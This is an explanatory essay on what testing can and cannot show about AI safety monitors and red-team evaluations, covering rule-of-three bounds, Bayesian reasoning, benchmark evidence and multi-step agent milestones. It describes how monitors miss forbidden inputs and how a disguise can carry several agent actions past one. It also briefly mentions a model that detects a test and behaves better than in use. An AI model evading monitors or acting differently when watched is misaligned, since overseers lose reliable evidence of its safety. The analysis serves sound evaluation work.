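# Showing that an AI safety monitor cannot fail, and showing only that it has not failed

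## What a safety monitor is, and the two claims made for one

A safety monitor is a component that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and either raises an alarm or lets them pass. It may be a few lines of code that apply a written rule, or a classifier, which is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort texts into kinds. Developers put monitors in front of chatbots and between AI agents and bank accounts, and they usually offer some evidence that the monitor works. That evidence may support the claim that the monitor has not failed so far, or the claim that it cannot fail. A long list of successes can make the first claim sound like the second, but the two need different kinds of support.

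### What a monitor takes in, and what it decides

Computer scientists study monitors under the name of runtime verification, the checking of a program while it runs. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) describes a monitor as something that observes an execution step by step and gives a verdict based on what it has observed so far. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) defines a monitor mathematically as a function that takes a trace, the finite sequence of events so far, and returns a verdict on whether the trace satisfies a stated property. Below, x is the input and M(x) is the verdict.

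Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills, and wants a payment monitor to stop the agent from sending more than $1,000 a day to accounts not on an approved list. The input x has to be the whole day's sequence of payment requests, since ten payments of $150 are each under the limit but together exceed it. At noon, with $600 gone to unapproved accounts, the agent has not broken the limit, but it may do so before midnight. For such cases Bollig allows a third verdict, "?", in addition to true and false, and a monitor gives true or false only when no continuation of the trace could change that verdict. A monitor in use must act on each request as it arrives, so its designer has to decide whether "?" counts as an alarm or a pass. For the payment monitor at noon, the sensible choice is to let the request pass.

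The second example is a text monitor, a trained classifier that must flag harmful prompts before they reach a chatbot. It scores each prompt and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Nobody wrote down the rule it uses to score prompts.

Neither monitor can detect an error that doesn't affect what it observes. Bollig gives the example of a system that emits the signal p at every step and may suffer an internal error that the observer cannot see. If the system switches to another signal, r, two steps after the error, an observer who knows how the system works can infer that the error occurred. If it keeps emitting p forever, no monitor can tell faulty runs from healthy ones. In a third case, r always follows the error but may take arbitrarily long to appear. An alarm that waits for r could then come too late to stop a payment. The payment monitor therefore needs a deadline as well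 as a rule, because it must raise the alarm before the payment leaves.

An alarm does not stop anything by itself, even if it is raised on time. According to *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018), a verification monitor does not influence the program it watches. The detection monitors in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) produce only a verdict of acceptance, rejection or an inconclusive end. Something or someone else has to act on the verdict. A gateway may refuse the payment, a switch may shut the agent down, or an operator may get a message. If the operator is asleep, the payment still goes through, even though the monitor worked correctly.

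### Demands, misses and false alarms

A demand is an occasion when the monitor should raise an alarm. A miss is a demand on which it raises no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing forbidden has happened.

An attack on an AI agent counts as a demand on the monitor only if the agent breaks a rule, because otherwise the monitor has nothing to catch. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of C-Trace, a rule-based monitor, on 400 attack dialogues in each case study. Each dialogue was meant to make the agent break a rule, and the paper reports separately how often the agent did. A record of 400 attacks without a miss might include 400 demands or only ten, and if it includes none, it is no evidence about misses.

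An evaluation, the tests that a laboratory runs on a model before release, is a monitor whose input is the whole model. The alarm is the verdict "unsafe", which should lead the laboratory not to release the model. A miss is an unsafe model that the evaluation passes. An evaluation that puts 10,000 prompts to a single model has therefore handled only one input, and measuring how often it misses requires running it on many models already known to be unsafe. Calling a model unsafe usually means that there is some prompt on which it would do something forbidden, so the verdict "safe" is already a claim about prompts that nobody has tried.

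### Three statements, two kinds of claim

We need three more terms to state the claims exactly. The relevant inputs, X, are the set of inputs that a claim about the monitor covers. The specification states precisely when the monitor must raise an alarm, marking some members of X as forbidden. The operational profile, Q, gives the probabilities of different inputs in real use. *Operational profiles*, a piece of university course material, defines it as the probability density over the entire input space that best represents how inputs will arise during the software's lifetime.

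(a) No miss occurred on the n inputs tried. That is, for each i from 1 to n, if xᵢ is forbidden, then M(xᵢ) = alarm.

(b) With confidence 1 − δ, the miss rate under the operational profile Q is at most p. That is, Pr(M(x) = pass | x is forbidden) ≤ p for x drawn at random from Q. The confidence level describes the method of calculating p. If the whole test were repeated many times, the method would give a p below the true miss rate in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions.

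(c) The monitor raises an alarm on every relevant input that is forbidden. In symbols, M(x) = alarm for every forbidden x in X.

Statement (a) is only a clean record. Statement (b) is what statisticians can infer from a clean record if the test inputs were drawn at random from Q. Both belong to the claim that the monitor has not failed, though (b) extends it to future use. Only (c) is the claim that the monitor cannot fail. Reliability engineers make much the same distinction. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse safety systems with two components, where one supports only a claim of reliability and the other is so simple and thoroughly analysed that a claim of "perfection" is plausible.

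A monitor can be very good by the standard of (b) and still fail (c). If the text monitor reads a million prompts a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful, and misses one in a thousand of the harmful ones, it misses about one harmful prompt a day. A company running a chatbot might be content with this, but (c) is false of the monitor, just as it would be if the monitor missed half of all harmful prompts.

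A single miss on a relevant input refutes (c), but successful tests alone cannot establish it while any forbidden input remains untried. Suppose the payment monitor M has handled a million test sequences without a miss. Choose a forbidden sequence x* that was not among them, and imagine a second monitor, M′, that behaves exactly like M except that it lets x* pass. The two monitors have identical test records, but (c) is false of M′, so the record cannot by itself show that (c) is true of M. After another million tests, the same argument applies to any forbidden sequence still untried.

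M′ may look like a philosopher's contrivance, but programmers produce such monitors by accident. Suppose one of them stores the day's total in cents, in an ordinary signed 32-bit integer. The largest total that fits is $21,474,836.47. A single payment of $21.5 million makes the variable wrap round to a negative number, which is comfortably below $1,000, and the monitor lets the payment pass. Tests with amounts near the limit would never reveal this, and those are the amounts a sensible tester would try first. (A monitor that draws random numbers as it works is in a worse position still, since success on an input today does not settle what it will do with the same input tomorrow.)

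### Dijkstra's remark

The contrast comes from *Notes on Structured Programming*, in which the Dutch computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) asked how anyone could know that a circuit in a computer at his university multiplied correctly. The circuit multiplied two 27-bit integers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years.

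Over its lifetime, then, the circuit would perform almost none of the multiplications it was supposed to get right. Dijkstra argued that we still require it to get all of them right because we do not know in advance which few it will perform. As a corollary, he stated that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!"

People usually quote the remark alone, which makes it sound hopeless. In the notes, Dijkstra was speaking of a mechanism treated as a black box, whose inside nobody examines, and he concluded that the only hope lay in taking its structure into account. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), he explained that someone who has studied the inside of a program may be able to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. Reasoning can then cover the vast majority of cases, which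 tests cannot. The million clean tests lacked this further assumption linking the tested cases to the rest. A reader with the payment monitor's source code can see the 32-bit variable and, once somebody has replaced it, can also see that no other total behaves oddly.

In the same essay, Dijkstra pokes fun at programmers who defend a failed program by saying it failed only in a very special case. He observes that mathematicians abandon a conjecture at the first counterexample. Which attitude is right depends on what the developer claimed. Rarity is a good defence of (b), provided the case really is rare under Q, but it is no defence of (c).

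Taken literally, the remark is a little too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an online commentary, points out that a finite set of possible inputs can be tested in full, and that tests do show the absence of bugs on the inputs tested. The second point is true but slightly alarming, because a developer could let X consist of only the n inputs already tried. Statements (a) and (c) would then be the same, and the developer could claim that the monitor provably never misses.

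### What (c) leaves open until someone fixes the terms

Until someone has fixed both the specification and the relevant inputs, then, (c) has no definite content. The payment monitor's rule fits in one sentence but leaves several questions open. Is a day a calendar day, and in which time zone, or is it any period of 24 hours? If it is a calendar day, an agent may send $900 at ten to midnight and another $900 at ten past. Does a refund reduce the total? May the agent itself add accounts to the approved list? X must be defined just as carefully. If X is the set of all request sequences that pass through the company's payment gateway, (c) may well be provable, but an agent's purchase of gift cards with a stored credit card falls outside X.

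In *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) consider software that drives an artificial heart and must raise an alarm when it detects a fault. They write that tests cover the cases engineers thought to run, while a proof covers every execution the specification allows. Several of them work for formal verification companies, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification, so their enthusiasm for proof is unsurprising. But they also grant that a proof is only as meaningful as the requirements and the model it rests on. If the specification omitted one kind of fault, even a sound proof would leave the patient unprotected against it.

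For the text monitor, (c) is hard even to state. No written definition of "harmful" settles every prompt, so developers rely on human raters, who disagree. The inputs are easier to define, but there are far too many of them. If a prompt may be 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of that length alone, vastly more than Dijkstra's 2⁵⁴. One could still make (c) a definite claim by taking X to be all such prompts and "forbidden" to mean whatever a named panel of raters would call harmful, but the claim would almost certainly be false.

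### The monitor that always raises an alarm

A monitor that raises an alarm on every input, M(x) = alarm for every x, makes (c) trivial to prove. It never misses, whatever the specification, the relevant inputs or the profile, but nobody could use it, because the agent would never pay a bill and the chatbot would never answer. A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. *SafetyDrift* (2026) includes this second case in its comparison of monitors for AI agents, as a row for having no monitor at all, with no detections and no false alarms.

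The other results in that comparison show why the two figures should be read together. The test set held 72 traces of agents at work, 38 with a violation and 34 without. A judge that assessed each step with three steps of context caught 57.9% of the violations but also flagged 47.1% of the safe traces. Tossing a coin for each trace would flag about 50% of each group. *SafetyDrift* proposes a monitor with an adjustable threshold and reports how its results change as the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.95. At higher thresholds, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more violations. Lowering the threshold is therefore enough to get a low miss rate, but the number of false alarms that result depends on how common harmless inputs are. For the text monitor with its million prompts a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean flagging nearly 10,000 harmless prompts daily, compared with at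 most 1,000 harmful ones.

Where a proof is possible, it can cover both directions, and (c) then becomes the stronger claim that M(x) = alarm if and only if x is forbidden. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a monitor with a machine-checked proof of this kind, for systems of several language-model agents. According to the paper, the two-sided proof was possible because the anomalies the monitor looks for, such as an agent reading the same record twice and getting different values, are fully decidable from the finished history of operations. The paper also states that most runtime-verification tools in use have no proof that their own code is correct.

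More often the two halves rest on different evidence. C-Trace has no misses by construction, provided that the software extracts the relevant facts from the dialogue exactly, which is a conditional form of (c). It raised no false alarms on 50 benign dialogues in each of four case studies, which is only a clean record, the counterpart of (a).

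## Random tests that found no failure

A monitor that has passed 50 random tests may still fail as often as one time in 17. This figure comes from a calculation that turns statement (a), a clean record, into statement (b), a bound on the failure rate at a stated confidence. The calculation applies to any monitor, even one whose inner workings are unknown.

### The rule of three

Suppose a monitor misses a fraction p of all demands, and a tester draws n demands at random from the operational profile, each independently of the others. The monitor catches each one with probability 1 − p, so it catches all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record takes a lot of luck. The tester decides how much luck is too much to believe in, conventionally anything with a probability below 5%, and rejects every p that would require it. The largest p that survives is the upper confidence bound.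 It solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the rule's formal treatment to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 (−ln 0.01).

The same calculation works for false alarms. C-Trace raised none on 50 benign dialogues, so the exact formula gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 5.8% on its false-alarm rate. This assumes that the dialogues were a random sample of benign use.

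Now suppose the text monitor catches all of 10,000 harmful prompts drawn at random from those it will receive in use. The upper bound on its miss rate is then 0.0003. At that rate, it would miss about one prompt every three days if it received 1,000 harmful prompts a day, as assumed earlier, and about 300 a day if it received a million. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests do not rule out a rate of 0.0003.

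Only demands count towards n. If the tester had drawn the 10,000 prompts from ordinary traffic, about ten would have been harmful, and the bound would be 26%.

The rule also gives the number of tests needed to support a target failure rate. To be 95% confident that the monitor misses at most one demand a year on average, the tester must run three years' worth of demands without a miss. That is about 1.1 million tests if the monitor receives 1,000 harmful prompts a day, and 1.1 billion if it receives a million a day.

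If the monitor misses something, the tester can still calculate an upper bound, which is the largest p for which the chance of that many misses or fewer is at least 5%. This is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound. One miss in 10,000 tests gives a bound of 0.00047, about 60% higher than the same number of tests with no misses would give.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free tests since the last repair. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it may be than the old one. If the miss came at test 6,000, the developers repaired the fault, and the remaining 4,000 tests found no failure, the bound is 3/4,000, or 0.00075. Running the first 6,000 prompts again adds little, particularly if the developers have since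 trained the classifier on them.

Test prompts are seldom independent either. Developers tend to write a few hundred templates and paraphrase each one, and a monitor that catches one paraphrase will probably catch the others in the same family. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.0003 to 0.001. Kaur calls the correction a first-order heuristic and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly. Under either method, a clean record is weaker evidence than it would be if the prompts were independent.

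A published record can even leave unclear what it counts. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an earlier language model from Anthropic, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. The rate per response is the relevant one for users, who receive individual responses, but nobody outside the company can calculate it.

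### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers ran into the limits of this arithmetic long before chatbots existed, because aviation requires very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is 10 divided by −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 10¹⁰ hours. They then calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, for the first failure.

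| Copies tested at once | Expected wait for the first failure (Butler and Finelli) | Failure-free time needed for 95% confidence (rule of three) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | about 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | about 340,000 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | about 34,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | about 340 years |

The last column is three times the middle one. The middle column is the average wait for a failure when the system exactly meets its target, and a tester who sees no failure in that time has not yet reached 95% confidence.

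The requirement is reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Similarly, a monitor on a large chatbot service is used so heavily that even a very low failure rate could lead to a failure.

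Testers of AI monitors have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can sometimes run tests much faster than real inputs arrive. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected wait for a system that can process a test input in a tenth of a second. If the system receives ten inputs a second in use, the wait is again over a million years. With one input an hour it falls to 31.7 years, and with one a month to 16 days. A payment monitor that meets a real violation once a month is in this last group, and a company can also run thousands of copies cheaply. For the text monitor, the main expense is deciding whether each answer was right, since a billion tests require a billion prompts that somebody has judged to be harmful. Butler and Finelli warned that this check often takes longer than running the program.

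Models of "reliability growth" use the history of repairs in place of the missing tests. They fit a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target at ten inputs a second, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Debugging gets slower because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of execution.

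A tester also cannot multiply the miss rates of two monitors unless their misses are independent. With independent misses and a miss rate of at most 0.0003 each, both would miss the same prompt at most 9 times in 100 million. Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program, all written to one specification, on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so if one version fails on an input, the next will probably fail too. Two classifiers trained on similar data could easily both miss a harmful request in an obscure dialect. The tester can test the pair as a single monitor, but 10,000 tests without a miss would support only a bound of 0.0003, the same as for any other monitor.

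In practice, engineers therefore make more modest claims. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻³ per demand requires about 4,600 failure-free demands, and 10⁻⁴ requires about 46,000, which agrees with the formula. He reports testing on that larger scale for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The tests were not statistically representative of real demands, so nobody could calculate a failure rate directly from them. Experts considered them alongside the other evidence and agreed to claim 10⁻³ instead of the 10⁻⁴ originally required.

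### Starting from a prior belief

A confidence bound says nothing directly about how likely the monitor is to survive next month. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, in which the assessor first describes her beliefs about the failure rate λ by a probability distribution and then updates it on the test results. They use a gamma distribution with two adjustable numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

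((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

An assessor who treats every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand sets a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula becomes t₀/(t + t₀). This equals one half when t = t₀, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To conclude that the median time to failure is 10⁹ hours, the assessor has to observe 10⁹ hours of operation without a failure.

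The calculation for demands is nearly the same. If every miss rate between 0 and 1 seems equally plausible before testing, then after n clean tests the monitor catches all of the next m demands with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean tests, the text monitor has an even chance of catching all of the next 10,000 harmful prompts. Those prompts would arrive over ten days at 1,000 a day, or in under 15 minutes at a million a day.

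An assessor can reach a stronger conclusion by starting from a stronger belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who requires a median of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. With a = 1, the median equals b before the test and b + t₀ after it, so the assessor must begin with a median of 999,000 hours, to which the test adds only a thousand. That initial belief may be sound if it rests on a simple design or a long record with similar products, but the assessor should then defend those as the grounds for trusting the monitor.

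A developer's good record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a method of building monitors has succeeded in all n attempts, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes in five attempts, the chance of success on the sixth is 6/7.

### How far a clean benchmark should change a belief

Kaur takes this question to red-team evaluations, in which a laboratory puts adversarial prompts to a model and counts the harmful answers. In the terms used earlier, such an evaluation is a monitor whose input is the whole model. Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model answers harmfully at a rate p, which is too high. Under the second, the rate is rp, which is acceptable. In most of the examples r is one half, since safety reports often claim to have halved a rate. If none of n independent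 prompts draws a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

Λ₀ is the probability of a clean result from the worse model divided by its probability from the better one. Multiplying the odds that the model is the worse one by Λ₀ gives the new odds. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds.

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result gives Λ₀ = 0.073, which cuts the odds that the model is the worse one almost fourteenfold. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77, and even odds become 0.77 to 1. A clean result is weaker evidence for rarer harms, because a benchmark of this size would probably miss a rare harm in either model.

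Kaur then asks how rare a harm can be before no affordable benchmark helps. If a laboratory can run at most N prompts, and wants a clean result to multiply the odds by τ or less, the limiting rate is approximately

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

With N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, meaning that the odds need only be halved, p_min is about 1.4 in 100,000. For any rarer harm, a benchmark that finds no failures cannot halve the odds within the budget. Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the most that a result can change the odds within a given budget.

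The threshold τ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator might think that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If she starts from even odds, she needs τ = 0.01, and the test has to find no failure in 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

These results follow from the formula, but what counts as "feasible" depends on Kaur's choice of N. A laboratory that can run ten million prompts and score them automatically lowers p_min a hundredfold. The results also depend on which hypotheses are compared. Comparing a failure rate p with zero, instead of with half of p, doubles the evidence from each clean trial when failures are rare. Even with these changes, a benchmark of a few hundred prompts is too small to test for a harm that occurs once in a million prompts.

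Kaur's audit applies this arithmetic to eight evaluation suites. Only the number of prompts varies between suites, because Kaur uses the same harm rates, taken from published estimates, for all of them. A model that answers harmfully once in a thousand prompts has a 59.4% chance of passing AdvBench with no failures, and a 73.1% chance of passing StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Used as monitors, both suites would therefore miss more than half of such models. Reducing the chance of a clean pass below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest suite in the audit has 2,100. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

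The suites do worse at comparing models. To detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability, a laboratory needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. AdvBench would detect the fall 22.6% of the time, and no suite would detect it more than 59.3% of the time. The audit is not a ranking, since the suites measure different things. For instance, XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, so its clean results are not evidence about harmful answers.

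Kaur also claims that at a harm rate of 1% a clean AdvBench result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. The arithmetic is right but easy to misread, because both results favour the better model. At that rate the worse model would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts and the better one between two and three, so a single harmful answer is closer to what the better model would produce. Kaur acknowledges that the direction of this evidence depends on the harm rate. In this example, a single harmful answer favours the worse model only when the rate is below about 0.27%. For much rarer harms, one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of the worse model, while a clean result hardly changes them.

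### Why a high success rate is not enough

Skilled red-teamers talk to the model, change tactics and try again rather than working through a fixed list, and laboratories often report their success rate. Kaur argues that this rate alone is the wrong measure. If a procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model with probability q₁ and from an acceptable one with probability q₀, a failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

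Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1. One failed campaign divides the odds by nine. A fixed benchmark comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do as much. Now keep q₁ at 0.9 but raise q₀ to 0.85. The red-teamers look just as successful, yet one failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5, and five failed campaigns together achieve less than the single one did before. If q₀ is also 0.9, failure tells us nothing, because the procedure works equally well on both kinds of model. (Kaur chose these values as illustrations and did not measure them on a real procedure.)

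A laboratory can measure q₁ with a positive control, a model that it knows to be unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. An expert who sends 100 messages, each depending on the last reply, has run only one trial. An independent trial has to start afresh with another person or random seed. The measured q₁ may mislead if the target model detects the test and behaves better than usual, because the control model may not do the same.

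The same reasoning applies to tests of a monitor. If even a poor classifier would catch all ten thousand harmful prompts in a test, catching them all is almost no help in telling a good classifier from a poor one.

### Failures of kinds nobody has seen

The bounds so far treat every failure alike, but a developer who has already found and repaired a fault may care more about new kinds of failure. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) set out to bound the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure that no earlier session contained. They call this probability the missing mass, a term from the statistician I. J. Good's 1953 work. For example, a naturalist can estimate the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the total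 number of sightings. If 12 species have turned up only once in 1,000 sightings, the estimate is 12/1,000.

Bounds built on this estimate usually assume that the naturalist fixed the number of sightings in advance. Developers instead check the results every few days and stop when they look good, which makes them more likely to stop at a figure that looks good only by chance. Li and colleagues therefore derive a bound that holds at every point in testing simultaneously, so a developer may stop whenever the bound falls below a chosen tolerance.

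Their method imagines a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that the probability of a new kind of failure is still at least u. After each session, the gambler's capital is multiplied by 1 + λ(u − Z), where λ is the size of the bet and Z is 1 if the session brought a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, and the probability of turning one pound into twenty is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. A twentyfold gain is therefore good reason to reject the hypothesis. Almost every failure in the early sessions is new, so a gambler who started then would lose heavily. To limit this loss, the method spreads the capital over bets that start at different times and averages over bet sizes.

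On SWE-Chat, a set of coding agent records, Li and colleagues report tighter bounds than a Good-style estimate corrected for repeated checks of the results. Their bound is also tighter than the uncorrected estimate, which carries no guarantee for a developer who keeps checking. They extend the method to cases where the test tasks come from a different distribution than real use, and to cases where a language model does part of the labelling.

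The guarantee leaves the developer of a safety monitor with two large problems, defining a kind of failure and checking whether repairs work. If every harmful prompt in a foreign language counts as one kind, then no such miss after the first is new, and the bound falls even though the monitor keeps missing them. A finer classification requires longer testing. Li and colleagues also let a developer count a failure as seen if an existing repair would prevent it, but the repair may fail, or may create a fault that the earlier sessions could not have revealed. Littlewood objected long ago to counting tests from before a repair for the same reason.

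### Tasks with several steps

Some dangerous tasks, such as an AI agent setting up its own servers, take many steps. Agents complete these tasks so rarely that evaluators divide each task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one, and test whether it can reach the next. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what evaluators can conclude if the agent fails every time.

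In one example, an agent attempts each of a task's four milestones ten times and fails every time. The evaluator wants to be 97.5% confident that the agent's probability of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If the agent had an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone, all 40 runs would fail with probability 2.5%. So 8.8% is roughly the highest success rate, assuming it is the same for every milestone, that is consistent with the failures at that confidence level. The number of attempts the agent can then be allowed in use without exceeding the 1% limit depends on what happens after a failure.

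If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. Any particular run of four attempts succeeds throughout with probability 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. In 169 attempts there are 166 places where such a run could start, and 166 times 6 in 100,000 is 1%. The clean record therefore covers 169 attempts. (A computer-assisted calculation stretches this to 185.)

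If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it loses only that attempt and can succeed with any four successes. The probability of that is about 0.8% with ten attempts and about 1.2% with eleven, so the same 40 failures now cover only ten attempts. A report of a clean record should include whether the agent can save its work, because that changes the number of attempts covered seventeenfold.

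Allowing more attempts also requires more evidence, and how much more depends on how much progress a failure erases. In the four-milestone case, when completion is rare, allowing ten times as many attempts requires about 1.8 times as many failed runs if failures erase all progress, but ten times as many if they erase none.

All this depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the agent in use is no more likely to pass a milestone, whatever has happened before, than it was from the prepared state. The audit does not test this. Suppose some hidden circumstance, such as a leaked password, makes every step succeed in one campaign out of ten and none succeed in the rest. In separate tests each milestone has a 10% success rate, so multiplying the rates for a two-step task gives 1%, but the true figure is 10%. A similar danger exists when a monitor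 must miss several consecutive actions before any damage occurs, because the disguise that gets the first action past it may get all of them past.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A clean record doesn't show how close the monitor came to failing. If the text monitor's threshold is 0.5, for example, a harmful prompt that scored 0.51 counts the same as one that scored 0.99. If many harmful prompts scored just above 0.5, the monitor will probably miss one soon. Researchers have tried to use such information to estimate rates that they could not measure by counting.

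Jones and colleagues (2025) use a modest evaluation to forecast harmful answers by a language model across a whole deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the approach. It starts with the probability, however small, that the model produces the bad behaviour when asked each test query repeatedly. It then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood, to forecast how likely the worst queries are to produce that behaviour when there are vastly more queries. The forecast is reliable only if the tail of the distribution keeps its shape beyond the data, which cannot be confirmed from the data themselves.

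The problem of estimating a single minute probability had received a careful experimental treatment a year earlier. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random strings of tokens to three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and asked how often each would produce a particular token next. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once. To learn the right answers, they ran each model on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs. (This also shows how large a test can be when a computer can recognise the failure by itself.)

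One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for the search. If the search makes an input a million times more likely than it would be in use, each hit on it counts as a millionth of a hit. The estimate is unbiased in principle, but it is zero if the search finds nothing. The other family uses activations, the numbers inside the network shortly before it chooses a token. Its main method splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real samples become 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This works if the two parts vary independently, which they may not in a real network.

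Importance sampling and the activation methods both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. Wu and Hilton were still interested in the activation methods because those methods do not depend on finding an actual failure. Someone who can find the failure by searching has less need for an estimate.

Parulekar and Liu found a weakness in the same benchmark's scoring. Many estimates in the original comparison were exactly zero, which made the error score infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody has outside an experiment. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero, and a new method that breaks a very rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of activations get some way towards the token, a tenth of those get further, and so on for nine stages, the event has a probability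 of one in a billion. At each stage, the method discards the activations that fell short and generates variations on the rest.

The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When errors in either direction counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. The score that Wu and Hilton had used penalizes an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as much as one ten times too high. Under that score, the older activation method did best because it tends to overestimate. An assessor of a safety monitor would probably prefer that bias. The methods that search for inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which is the error she should fear most because it wrongly suggests that failure is impossible.

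Later work studies more realistic failures. Parulekar and Liu report that Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query by pushing its activations towards unsafe answers, then correcting the estimate for that push. Dorman and colleagues (2026) sample whole answers instead of single tokens.

These estimates lack the guarantee of the rule of three, which assumes nothing about how the monitor works, because they all assume some regularity that connects what the tester has seen to what she has not. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software has such regularity, because a digital system can respond quite differently to two nearly identical inputs. In the faulty payment monitor with the 32-bit variable, for example, the stored figure rises further above the $1,000 limit as the day's total climbs from $2,000 to $2 million to $21 million. A tester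 extrapolating from that figure would conclude that a miss was becoming less likely, but at $21.5 million the monitor lets the payment through.

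## Tests by opponents, and tests that do not resemble use

The bound of 3/n on a monitor's miss rate holds under four conditions. The tester draws the inputs from the operational profile, the trials are independent, the judge of the results is always right, and the monitor in use is the one the tester tried. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, report hearing from safety assessors that many developers just want to "put in the numbers". They warn that this generally won't work, because the conditions seldom hold.

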